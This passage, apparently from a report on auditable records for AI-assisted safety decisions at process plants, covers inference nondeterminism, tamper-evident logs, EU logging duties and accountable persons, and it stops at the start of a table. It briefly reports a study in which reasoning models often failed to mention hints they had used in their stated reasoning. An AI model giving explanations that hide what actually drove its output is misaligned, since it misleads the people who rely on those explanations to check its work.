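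Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the model always takes the token with the highest score. This is called greedy decoding. Rounding may still make the text differ between runs, though many people expect it to be the same every time. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100 and four lots of 0.4. If it adds each 0.4 to 100 in turn, every sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and the total rounds to 102. A rival token with a score of 101 would win only in the first case.

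Real computers keep more digits in most of their sums, but the same thing happens when two scores are very close. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of addition depends on how many requests the hardware processes in a batch. The same prompt can therefore produce different text when processed alone than when processed with other users' requests. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a rounding difference changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter", and the rest of the text may then diverge. It also mentions fast calculation routines whose order of execution varies from run to run.

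*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how the results of greedy decoding varied across twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Results varied more for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, than for other models. The results varied substantially with BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores two to three significant digits, but hardly varied with FP32, which stores about seven. A company that runs its own model could therefore use FP32 to reduce the variation, though the model would run more slowly and use more memory. Customers of an online service usually can't control the number format or the batch.

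Replay can also become impossible if the supplier withdraws the model or the model's sources change. If the tool searches the plant's documents before it answers, next year it will find revision 8 of the bypass procedure, although the supervisor's recommendation came from revision 7. A link in the record would then open the wrong revision. Live data has the same problem, since the tank's level and the list of other bypasses will have changed within the hour.

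The company therefore has to store the following when the AI tool produces its recommendation:

- the exact text that went to the model, including any instructions that the supplier's software added
- copies of the retrieved passages, with the revision of each document
- a snapshot of the plant data that the tool read
- the model requested, any model identifier that came back, the settings and the time
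- the complete output, before anyone edited it

If a supplier refuses to disclose its added instructions or does not report which model ran, the record should read "not disclosed by the supplier", because a blank would look like an oversight.

With these items, an investigator can reconstruct the AI's contribution without rerunning the tool. Rerunning it can then show how stable the recommendation was. For an important decision, the engineers can run the tool several times before approving it and keep all the answers. Ten runs with the same recommendation are reassuring but weak evidence of stability. Even if the runs are independent, the tool could give a different recommendation in up to 26% of runs at 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

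### The model's own explanation

The AI tool's output might also include an explanation, such as that twelve hours is acceptable because the second gauge is in good condition. The record should include this explanation because the supervisor may have relied on it and anyone can check whether the gauge was in good condition. However, the explanation does not prove that the gauge's condition led the model to recommend twelve hours.

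In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints in test questions and measured how often models that used a hint mentioned it in their stated reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not engineering decisions, so the percentages may not apply to a current tool. The results are still a good reason not to treat stated reasoning as a log of what happened inside the model.

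Explanations can also make a reviewer too confident. Tan cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Asking the tool for its reasons after an incident is even less useful. The model, possibly a newer version, generates a new answer, and the only information it has about the earlier decision is what the investigator puts in the prompt. The answer may sound convincing, but it isn't evidence from the night of the bypass. It should go into the investigation file with its own date.

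A better test is to change an input and run the tool again. If it still recommends twelve hours when the data shows the second gauge as faulty, the gauge's condition probably had little to do with the recommendation. The engineers should run both versions several times, because a difference between two single runs could come from sampling or rounding. This replay gives evidence about how the tool behaves, provided the same model is still available.

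### The Cambrian line, 2017

A British railway inquiry shows how investigators manage when records are missing. On the morning of 20 October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran without seven temporary speed restrictions. The signalling system used conventional software, not AI. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) published its findings two years later.

According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the line has no trackside speed signs, and a control centre sends the limits to a screen in the driver's cab. When a signalling computer restarted late on 19 October, it should have received seven speed restrictions again from a separate server, but it didn't. The signallers' display still held the data from before the restart, so it wrongly showed all seven as loaded. The procedure required signallers to compare the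 display with a printed list, which could not have revealed the problem. The next morning a train travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing enough warning. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported the fault.

RAIB found only limited information from the original design work on the server, so the supplier's successor company had to reverse engineer the software to understand how it operated. This worked, but RAIB describes it as time-consuming.

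The loss of operating data did more lasting damage. While trying to restore the service, staff deleted a database without saving a copy, and new entries overwrote an event log. Neither the railway nor the supplier had given them guidance on what to save first. This data would have shown whether the database was corrupt. Without it, RAIB could only call corruption the "probable" cause, which in its reports means highly likely with a small element of uncertainty. It also couldn't tell whether a person, a software error or a hardware fault had caused the corruption.

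As a form of replay, engineers built a replica of the system in a laboratory in France and found that stopping one part of the server program reproduced the failure. A corrupt database entry could stop that part, and no other failure mode they tested matched the events. The replica showed how the failure could have happened, but confirming that explanation would have required the deleted data.

There is less evidence about the effect of missing assurance records. RAIB could not establish why the hazard analysis missed that the upload and the display relied on the same part of the program, and the supplier could not produce any documented analysis of this weakness. But missing records are not the only reason the oversight remains unexplained. RAIB also decided not to pursue the exact history, because everyone's processes had changed considerably and it expected to learn little more about safety.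 It thought its lessons about the design process would hold even if something other than corruption had started the failure.

The investigators could be much more specific where documents had survived. They compared the requirements at two levels and found that neither set included a requirement for the display to receive its data by an independent route. They could also trace the independent assessor's work. The Welsh system's safety justification relied on a French project that used the same server, and the assessor raised a serious observation because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. It closed the observation after receiving a review by the French client. The French designers later changed their system to keep the restrictions through a restart, but neither the assessor nor the railway in Britain knew about the change. The safety report had not mentioned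 that the French design was unfinished. In RAIB's view, recognising this might have led to a further review. The assumptions and reopening fields are intended for cases like this.

RAIB recommended a procedure for capturing data after any future failure on these lines, and the rail regulator lists the recommendation as implemented (ORR, 2021). The regulator gives the same status to a recommendation that the supplier review its safety processes, including how it keeps records (ORR, 2020). A company that uses AI tools could similarly list what staff must save after an incident before they restart, update or clear anything.

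### Short, standard and full records

If every decision needs a full record, people will soon start copying the last one. IEC's draft accepts that the degree of rigour should vary, and the factors it lists include the consequence, the nature of the hazards, the SIL and the novelty of the design. It doesn't explain how to combine them. A simple rule can use two questions:

1. If the decision is wrong, could someone die or suffer serious injury?
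2. Would a named check catch the error early enough to undo the decision before it does harm?

| Worst credible result of a wrong decision | A named check would catch it in time | No such check |
|---|---|---|
| No death or serious injury | Short record | Standard record |
| Death or serious injury | Standard record | Full record |

The second question is stricter than asking whether someone can reverse the decision. A supervisor can end a bypass in a minute, but that doesn't help if the tank overflows before he learns that the gauge is wrong. The record should move up one level if anyone involved objected to the decision, or if the company is using the tool, or a new version of it, for this type of work for the first time. If people disagree about the answer to either question, they should use the less favourable answer.

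A short record contains the question, the decision, a one-sentence reason, the approver's name and the time. It would suit a decision to calibrate a sensor two months early on the AI's advice, where a mistake would waste an hour of a technician's time.

A standard record has all fourteen fields, most of them one line long, and refers to numbered versions of documents the company keeps elsewhere.

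A full record also includes copies of those documents, the rejected options with the reasons for rejecting them, and objections in the words of the people who raised them. It describes each check in enough detail for someone to repeat it. SIL assignment normally needs a full record, because the later documents can all be consistent with the assigned level even when that level is wrong.

Only the part of the record that people write needs to vary this much. Software can automatically save the prompt, retrieved text, settings and output for every decision, whatever its level. A record with fifty pages of plain text takes up about 150 kilobytes, so a thousand of them a year would need roughly 150 megabytes. Drawings and screen images take up more space, but storage is unlikely to be the main cost.

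Bypasses look difficult under this rule, because an overflow could kill someone and a supervisor can't write a full record in the middle of the night. The company can do most of the work in advance by preparing one full record for the bypass procedure, with limits on time and a second person who checks the gauge before the bypass starts. Each bypass within those limits then needs only a standard record, and one outside them needs a full record of its own. For the sensor replacement, with invented details, the standard record might read:

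- **Question and options:** replace the level sensor tonight with the trip bypassed, or wait for the planned shutdown on Thursday
- **System and configuration:** tank overflow trip, logic program version 12; sensor reads low and is getting worse
- **Input data:** plant status at 21:40, bypass procedure revision 7, list of bypasses in force
- **Assumptions:** level rises slowly enough for the operator to stop the inflow by hand
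- **AI model and settings:** attachment 1, saved automatically
- **Prompt and retrieved documents:** attachment 2
- **Full output:** attachment 3
- **What the reviewer saw:** summary page only; screen image in attachment 4
- **Checks made:** second operator compared the gauge with a manual measurement at 21:50; difference 1 cm
- **Changes and disagreements:** AI suggested twelve hours; reduced to eight because nobody can watch the gauge after 06:00
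- **Reasons:** sensor may fail completely before Thursday; operator guards the level during the work
- **Approval:** shift supervisor, by name, at 22:00, under procedure revision 7
- **Conditions:** operator stays at the gauge and stops the inflow at 85%; bypass ends at 06:00
- **Reopening events:** gauge fault, operator called away, or work unfinished at 05:00; operator reports any of these to the supervisor

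The condition about the operator is essential because eight hours of bypass with nobody guarding the level would add about 0.0009 to the trip's average probability of failure for the year. With yearly testing, the trip already has no margin below the target of 0.005.

The supervisor should complete the record before the bypass starts. If an emergency forces him to act first, he should write down his reasons before the end of the shift and mark the entry as written afterwards. If he later remembers something or changes his mind, he should add a dated note and leave the original wording unchanged.

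## Keeping the records intact and available

A dated note is of little use if someone can rewrite the entry above it unnoticed. Suppose the tank overflowed during the bypass because the operator stopped the inflow at 93%, although the recorded condition was to stop it at 85%. Anyone who can edit the database could change "85%" to "95%", and the operator would appear to have followed the condition. A company can't easily prevent every such edit, because some administrator always has access to the storage, but it can use tamper-evident storage, which makes edits detectable.

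### From a hash to an outside witness

To detect changes to a file, software first calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash of 64 characters, and changing "85%" to "95%" in the file would give a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to create a second file with the same hash, so if a hash calculated at 22:00 still matches the file, the file hasn't changed since then. But if the hash is stored in the same database as the record, whoever edits the record can also replace the hash.

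Chaining makes this harder. The software adds the previous record's hash to each new record before hashing it:

hash of record 41 = SHA-256(record 41 + hash of record 40)

Editing record 40 in a hash chain breaks its link with record 41, unless the editor recalculates every later hash. The chain therefore exposes a single altered, removed or reordered record, but it doesn't stop someone from using a computer to recalculate a thousand hashes in a moment. Someone can also delete the last ten records without leaving a visible fault in the chain.

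A digital signature on a record lets anyone with the public key confirm that a holder of the matching secret key signed exactly that text. The reader has to get the public key separately from the record, because a forger can attach his own key to a forged record. A signature doesn't show that the supervisor read what he signed. If a server signs every record automatically, the signature identifies only the server, and the supervisor's login is the evidence that he approved the record. A company that holds the secret key can also rewrite the whole chain of records and sign it again.

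Trusted time-stamping limits backdating. An outside service receives a hash of the record, adds the time from its own clock and signs both, without seeing the record. This proves that the record existed by that time, so nobody can write a record after the overflow and get a time stamp from before it. However, someone could prepare two versions beforehand, have both stamped and later produce the more convenient one.

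The last step is to give an outside party evidence that the owner can't alter. Every night, for example, the company could send its insurer the latest hash in the chain and the number of records. An honest insurer that keeps these messages can then show whether anyone has shortened or rewritten the chain up to that point. Records written since the last message can still be changed without detection. If the bypass starts at 22:00, the tank overflows at 23:00 and the message goes out at midnight, someone has an hour after the overflow to change the record. For decisions that need a full record, and for every bypass, the company should send the hash immediately. A hash can't restore a lost record, so the company also needs a complete copy at another site, under a different administrator.

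These steps don't prove that the records are true or complete. If the second operator never measured the tank, the entry "difference 1 cm" is false even if nobody has altered it since. The company can find some missing records by comparing the records it has with a list from another source. For example, the trip's logic unit may log every bypass, and each log entry should match one decision record. Hazards that someone considered and dismissed aren't logged automatically, so the assessor has to compare the records of them with the safety plan.

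### When a record counts as saved

A crash can destroy a record as completely as a dishonest colleague can. The screen may show "saved" while the record is still only in the computer's working memory, and a power cut at that moment erases it. Beshane (2026) explains in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a system that reports success before writing anything to permanent storage can't guarantee that the evidence will survive.

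Beshane built a prototype that checks AI requests against a fixed policy, records each result and returns a signed receipt. The receipt describes the record as durable only if the computer has confirmed the write to storage. With four parallel threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes, the measurements were:

| What the system does before it replies | Median time | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy and keeps no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1.7 million |
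| Signs a record without waiting for storage | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Signs a record after storage confirms the write | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

Waiting for storage takes over a hundred times longer, which matters to a service with thousands of requests a second but not to a supervisor who has just spent twenty minutes on a bypass. Even at the slowest rate, the system could record about 21 million decisions a day. A plant should therefore require its software to wait for storage before reporting success.

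If the prototype fails to write a record, it stops, because continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. A plant that copies this behaviour should keep paper forms ready so that a full disk doesn't prevent staff from replacing a failing sensor.

The prototype can also seal many records under one signed hash. It hashes each record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one remains (a Merkle tree). The company needs about 17 other hashes to show that a record belongs to a set of 100,000, so an assessor can check the bypass record without seeing the rest of the plant's files. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

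The supervisor should keep his own copy of the receipt. If the record later changes or disappears, he can challenge the company to produce the record that matches his receipt.

Beshane ran the tests on one Apple computer with one simple policy and no language model, so the timings will differ elsewhere. The guarantee depends on the operating system and the disk working as documented. It also covers only one machine, so a fire could destroy every durable record. The prototype can't detect an administrator who restores an older valid copy of all the records, or one who replaces the keys, logs and checking software together. It stores a hash of the prompt instead of the text, which protects privacy. But nobody can recover a prompt from its hash, so a plant has to keep the text as well.

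Beshane rebuilt the system because the released version had not reproduced the performance an earlier paper claimed for it. Buyers of audit software should ask for a demonstration in which someone cuts the power.

### What happened after the approval

A perfectly preserved approval doesn't show that anyone carried it out. Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, a protocol for evidence about individual AI decisions, keeps four kinds of evidence in separate records. The first version of the paper appeared in August 2026 and a revision in September. Applied to the bypass, the four kinds might look like this:

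| Evidence | For the bypass | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The supervisor approves eight hours | Whether the instruction reached anyone |
| Control | The technician confirms that she received the instruction | Whether the trip went out of service |
| Execution | The logic unit reports the bypass on at 22:10 and off at 05:40 | Whether the trip works again |
| Effect | A second technician tests the trip and the valve closes | Whether the decision was right |

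Separate records make a missing test visible, whereas a single entry such as "bypass completed" would hide it. The protocol's checking software labels a check "missing" if there is no evidence for it, and uses different labels for evidence of failure and for contradictory evidence. It doesn't assume that an unrecorded action never happened. It also compares the action authorised with the action carried out, which would reveal a bypass of the wrong trip. Records of observed effects include whether the observer was independent of the person or system that acted.

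Abak grades each record's protection separately. The lowest grade requires a consistent hash, the next requires a signature from a key the reader already accepts, and the highest requires an independent witness to the chain. Even the highest grade doesn't show that the reported event took place.

All 54 commands in the release test succeeded, but the Abak project wrote and ran them. An outside developer wrote a separate program to verify records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. The Abak project attributes the remaining case to an error in the expected result. The developer had the expected results in advance, so the agreement is weaker evidence. Another outsider produced valid records, but for an older version, so nobody has yet shown that two independent programs can exchange records in the current version. Abak reports no measurements of speed or storage and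 no independent security audit.

The protocol covers decisions such as releasing or blocking an AI output, so a plant would have to adapt it for bypasses. It also allows a record to name the policy behind a decision without including the exact version in force. The bypass record avoids this weakness by citing revision 7 of the procedure, as long as the company keeps a copy of that revision. A plant can easily separate the evidence without the protocol by keeping four linked entries in its maintenance database.

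### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation both impose specific duties about logs. The AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, and the Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The Machinery Regulation mainly addresses machine manufacturers.

| Duty | Who has it | Minimum period | Applies from |
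|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12: build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | Throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26: keep the logs under one's control | Provider and deployer | Six months | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 18: keep the technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service | Same dates |
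| Machinery Regulation, Annex III: log interventions and uploaded versions of safety software | Manufacturer, through the machine's design | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III: record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour | Manufacturer, through the machine's design | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
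| Machinery Regulation, Article 10: keep the technical documentation | Manufacturer | Ten years after the machine goes on the market or into service | 20 January 2027 |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to technically allow automatic logging over its lifetime, but it doesn't require anyone to keep each log that long. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and the retention period must also suit the system's purpose.

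The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 without changing their content. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as certain systems in critical infrastructure, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU product law already covers, they begin on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when the duties begin stays outside them until its design changes significantly, with an exception for public authorities. If a tool changes every few months, the company should ask which updates the supplier regards as significant.

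The amendment also moved machinery to a separate part of the Act, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on logging capability and on providers' retention of logs, but Article 26 isn't among the rules they must reflect. A factory that uses such a machine therefore can't assume that the deployer's six-month rule on keeping logs will carry over.

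Van der Zwaan (2026), of the software-testing company Solid Sands, also gives 20 January 2027 as the date when the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive. The regulation's five-year and one-year logs exist only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request. A plant that wants the data for its own investigations should agree on this when it buys the machine.

### When the duties reach a supporting tool

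The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI don't apply to these assistants in most cases. The Act treats AI connected with a product as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either the product itself or a safety component. An assistant that drafts a hazard list in an office is not a component of the tank. The July amendment also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or quality control.

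However, the amendment limits this exclusion, so a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. This could matter most for supporting tools used in critical infrastructure. Annex III of the Act includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which covers a gas network but not a petrol depot. If a gas company buys a tool whose stated purpose is to prevent accidents during bypasses, its lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether advice to a supervisor makes the tool a safety component. The provider can claim an exemption for some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but must document that assessment before selling the tool. The gas company should ask for a copy and keep it with its own reasons for treating the tool as high-risk or not.

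The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines machinery as an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part. The tank isn't machinery, though its motor-driven pump is. Software counts as a safety component only if its maker sells it separately to fulfil a safety function in machinery. A tool that recommends test dates has no such function.

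The regulation can apply to an AI tool's work even if it doesn't cover the tool itself. If an AI assistant drafts the safety program for a packaging machine, the machine has to log each version that someone uploads, and the program logic may have to go into the technical documentation. A company that modifies a machine also becomes its manufacturer if the original manufacturer did not foresee the change, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs certain additional protective measures. Someone who approves such a change on an AI tool's advice may take on the ten-year documentation duty without noticing. The change-approval record should therefore state whether the change makes the company the manufacturer.

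Where neither regulation applies, the documentation requirements of IEC 61508 still do if the company works to that standard.

### The AI logging standards

Two standards are meant to explain how to meet Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging for AI systems in general, and prEN 18229-1 links it to the AI Act. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. DIN's project entry has since used the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still lists the European version as a final draft. The international text may therefore be complete, but the entry gives no publication date. It is worth checking the ISO catalogue before citing the standard.

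VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association, summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970. In that draft, three situations trigger logging: routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. A supervisor reducing a recommended time from twelve hours to eight would presumably count as human oversight. The information to log includes error details, retries, fallbacks, time stamps and user identities. The draft sets no fixed data format, although an annex offers a sample structure. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the standard and still export logs that the plant can't combine.

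CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18229-1, has clauses on choosing which events to log, continually reviewing that choice, storing and protecting logs, and informing users. It is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, though a plant could use it as a checklist when buying a tool. Neither standard describes a decision record, so a log that fully meets both might contain the recommendation and the supervisor's click but not his reason for choosing eight hours.

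### Six months of logs and thirty years of plant

If the tank overflows eighteen months after the maintenance manager postponed the valve test, a supplier that keeps logs for six months will have deleted the AI's recommendation a year earlier. Even the ten-year rule for documentation is short for a plant that runs for thirty years, because the period starts when the product goes on the market or into service.

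The legal minimum retention periods serve authorities that supervise products, but a plant needs its records for as long as someone relies on the decision. The company should therefore keep hazard lists, SIL assignments, designs and changes available until it has dismantled the equipment, and longer if a legal claim is still possible. A bypass ends within hours, but an assessor may want to see how often the plant bypassed a trip over several years, so ten years would be a sensible minimum for bypass records. Thirty years of text would take up only about 4.5 gigabytes.

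According to VDE's summary, however, the ISO/IEC draft expects long-term storage only for logs needed for regulatory or legal purposes. An AI tool may therefore delete its logs by default. The company should change that setting or copy the logs to its own archive before the tool deletes them.

Digital protection can also weaken over thirty years, because researchers may find flaws in a hash or signature method and time-stamping services may close. The company should have its archive stamped again with a newer method while the old one is still secure, and keep the public keys with the records. If the company revokes a supervisor's key when he retires, Abak's protocol reduces his old records to the lowest grade, whatever date he wrote on them. An independent time stamp can show a human reader that he signed before the revocation, but this doesn't change the protocol's grade.

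A record also has to remain readable. Plain text and PDF/A, a version of PDF for archives, are safer than the database format of one maintenance program. Once a year, someone who didn't create the archive should pick a few old records, restore them from the second copy and check their hashes.

The company may have to delete names and other personal data earlier than the rest of the record. If it keeps this data in a separate file and stores only the file's hash in the chain, it can delete the file without breaking the chain, and later readers will still see that a file existed. The company needs to add a random string to the file before hashing it, because otherwise anyone with a list of employees could hash each name and find the match.

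### Evidence that an AI supplier holds

When an AI tool runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may hold the only copy of the full prompt, the model version and the log. The plant should export these automatically with every decision, because a request after an accident may come too late. Some evidence will still stay with the supplier, and the contract should cover it:

- **Export:** the supplier delivers prompts, retrieved text, outputs, settings and times in a documented format that the plant can read without the supplier's software.
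- **Retention:** the supplier keeps its own logs for an agreed period and suspends deletion as soon as the plant reports an incident.
- **Model changes:** the supplier identifies the model behind each output and gives notice, for example six months, before it changes or withdraws one.
- **Access:** the plant's assessor and accident investigators may see the evidence under a confidentiality agreement.
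- **End of contract:** the supplier hands over everything it holds about the plant's decisions before deleting it, including after a takeover or insolvency.

A small plant may not be able to negotiate such terms with a large AI company. If it can't, it should use the tool only for decisions it could justify from its own copies.

The AI Act gives limited help. Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model or tool for someone else's high-risk AI system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. This rule doesn't help a plant that only uses an advisory tool. A plant that turns a general assistant into a high-risk system becomes the provider. The original supplier must then share technical documentation and known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk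 one. The plant should look for such a clause before it adapts the tool.

Engineers can use the notice period before a model is withdrawn to rerun it on important decisions that are still in force. They should mark the results as later runs and save them with the original records.

Suppliers often treat their added instructions as a trade secret. For each decision, the supplier can instead give the plant a hash of the instructions combined with a random string, and keep the text and the string to itself. An investigator who later obtains both under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that the text is the version the model received, provided the supplier hashed the right text. The contract should require the supplier to keep both for as long as the plant keeps its record, so that they are still available to check.

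## Choosing the person who answers for the decision

An investigator who finds the shift supervisor's name in the approval field will question him first. That is fair only if the supervisor was in a position to decide. If he had no power to refuse the bypass, or no way to see that the second gauge was overdue for calibration, he can explain very little. The company therefore must decide who answers for each kind of decision before anyone approves an AI tool's recommendation.

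### Four senses of responsibility

"Who was responsible?" can mean several things, and people in an investigation easily slip from one meaning to another. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, separate four senses, building on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For the bypass they would look like this:

- **Role responsibility** covers the duties that come with a position. The supervisor decides on bypasses during his shift, and the operator watches the gauge.
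- **Causal responsibility** means having contributed to the outcome. If the tank overflows, the faulty gauge, the AI's recommendation and the supervisor's approval may all be causes.
- **Legal responsibility** means that someone may have to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment.
- **Moral responsibility** means being answerable for what one did or failed to do.

The person who helped cause an accident can be different from the person whose role included the decision. For example, a technician who entered the wrong calibration date months earlier may have helped cause an overflow, although deciding on bypasses was never part of her role.

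Philosophers often link moral responsibility to praise and blame, or ask whether the person acted voluntarily. Ryan and colleagues at the University of York consider these approaches too condemnatory for safety engineering, where a good organisation encourages people to report mistakes without fear. Some risk also remains however carefully people work. They therefore base moral responsibility on answerability. A person is answerable for a decision if it is appropriate to ask them to justify it, and whether they deserve blame depends on the reasons they give.

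The investigator might ask the supervisor why he allowed eight hours. If he replies that the sensor might have failed before Thursday, that an operator was guarding the level, and that a colleague had just checked the gauge by hand, he has given a good answer, even if the colleague invented the measurement. Replying only that the tool recommended a bypass would be a poor answer, even if the tank had not overflowed.

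Staff may still take any request for reasons as an accusation, especially if the company asks only after accidents. If the company also asks about ordinary decisions, including some that turned out well, these requests become more routine.

### Why an AI tool cannot answer

An AI tool can have a task, and its output can help cause an accident. Ryan and colleagues still treat the tool only as a possible cause, because they hold that answerability requires moral agency, which an AI system lacks, as well as some causal contribution. When a person fails in a task, by contrast, their role responsibility may turn into answerability or legal liability.

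A language model can't answer for a decision, even though it will produce a justification whenever someone asks for one. It has no authority that the company could withdraw, and it can't commit to deciding differently next time. Greater accuracy would improve its recommendations but change neither fact. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argued in 2022 for programming AI systems to be responsible, but Ryan and colleagues note that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

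An approval field that contains "AI system" gives an investigator nobody to question. If the system's recommendation was a cause of the incident, the investigator has to find the people who chose the tool, set it up, supplied its data and accepted what it recommended.

### Conditions for a fair appointment

The accountable person is the named individual who has the authority to accept or refuse and must explain and justify the decision. An appointment is fair if it meets five conditions, all of which a company can test before the first decision.

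| Condition | Test | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | Ask for the last refusal and find out what happened next | Someone more senior reversed it, or nobody remembers one |
| Competence in the hazard and in the tool's limits | Hide the AI's answer and ask how the tank could overflow during the bypass; then ask when the tool is likely to be wrong | The person can only repeat the tool's explanation |
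| Access to the evidence | Pick two facts from a recommendation and ask him to open their sources from his usual workplace | He has to ask a colleague or the supplier |
| Enough time | Time the necessary checks and multiply by the number of decisions on a busy shift | Approvals follow one another faster than anyone could check |
| Freedom from production pressure | Find out who bears the cost of a refusal and who writes his appraisal | He must explain every refusal but no approval |

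A supervisor may have authority on paper only. If a planner can overturn his refusal by phoning the plant manager, the plant manager is making the decision, and the approval field should contain her name. If he has never refused a request, that is weaker evidence that he lacks authority, since the requests may all have been good. A supervisor who cuts a request from twelve hours to eight, and whose change stands, clearly has some authority.

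The two kinds of competence often belong to different people. The process engineer knows how the tank can overflow, and a data specialist knows how the tool works. The approver should know which facts the tool can't access, what its summary page leaves out and which mistakes it has made at this plant, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics of a language model. The approver needs a new briefing whenever the supplier changes the model.

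Time is the easiest condition to calculate and probably the one that AI tools make hardest to meet, because they speed up drafting more than checking. If a tool recommends new test dates for 30 valves and each recommendation takes 15 minutes to check, the maintenance manager needs seven and a half hours. If he approves the whole list in a one-hour meeting, he can have properly checked at most four recommendations. The company could spread the list over several weeks, appoint more approvers or let ordinary software check the routine items.

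Production pressure is harder to measure because a supervisor who knows what an idle pipeline costs doesn't need an order to keep it running. Ryan and colleagues, citing published analysis of the fatal test-car collision in Tempe, Arizona, note that staff at the company testing the car felt discouraged from raising safety concerns. A company can reduce the pressure by having someone outside production write the supervisor's appraisal, and by deciding in advance that refusing a bypass won't count against his shift's output.

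If an appointment fails a test, the company can correct the problem, give the decision to someone else or have it made without AI. The person should also be able to decline the appointment. A one-page appointment letter is enough, and should list the decisions the person may take, their limits, the resources available and the deputy, who has to meet the same conditions. Where a procedure refers only to "the duty supervisor", the roster must show one name for every hour of the year.

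Some decisions remain in force after the person who made them has left the post. Suppose the maintenance manager postpones the valve test by a year and leaves after four months. An investigator can still ask him why he did it, but he can no longer bring the test forward. His successor should receive a list of the decisions in force, with their conditions and the events that would reopen them, and sign for them. She then answers for leaving the postponement in place, but not for the original reasons.

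### What the functional-safety standards and the AI Act require

The standards cover part of this choice. Clause 6 of IEC 61508-1 requires an organisation to appoint one or more people with overall responsibility for the system or for the lifecycle phases it handles. Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety* explains that the 2010 edition made it mandatory for the organisation to identify everyone who carries out a defined activity, and for all of them to be competent. Previously, competence was mandatory only for functional safety assessment.

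The competence a person needs depends on the job, and one of the factors in clause 6 is the novelty of the design or procedures. An unfamiliar AI tool adds novelty, so a supervisor who was competent to approve bypasses without it may need training before using it to approve them.

For process plants, Primatech's *Process Safety Competence and the IEC 61511 Standard* summarises the rule as requiring "persons, departments or organizations" to be competent in the activities for which they are accountable. A plant could therefore make the maintenance department accountable for test intervals without naming anyone. That may satisfy the competence rule, but it leaves an investigator with no named person to ask about the reasoning behind a decision. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* recommend that companies start managing competence, then document, challenge and review it regularly.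 A change of AI model is a good time for such a review.

The third edition is unlikely to add much on the competence of people who use AI tools. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 limits its human-factors requirements to hazard and risk analysis, but it adds a binding annex on minimum levels of independence for verification, validation, audit and assessment. The annex affects whom a company can appoint, because the person who approves a decision can't also be its independent assessor.

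The EU's AI Act is stricter about naming people. Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to natural persons (individual people, not a department) who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the overseer can understand its limits and disregard or override its output.

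These rules cover authority and competence directly. Time and access to evidence could reasonably count as support, but Article 26 has no explicit rule on production pressure. Overseeing an AI system differs from approving a safety decision. For example, the overseer might notice that the tool has recommended increasingly long bypasses since March, while the supervisor decides whether to approve tonight's bypass. One person can do both jobs if the company records both.

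If a deployer fails to assign oversight, the deployer, not the employee it should have appointed, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The duty to assign oversight starts on the same dates as the duty to keep logs. A plant can use the wording of Article 26 as a short checklist even for an advisory tool outside the high-risk rules. IET also wants owners and users of AI systems to have clearly stated responsibilities, whatever the legal category.

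### Three professions that name someone

Hospitals, engineering practices and airlines have long experience with named responsibility, and they attach it to different things.

| | Clinical Safety Officer (England) | Engineer in responsible charge (US) | Accountable manager (EU aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
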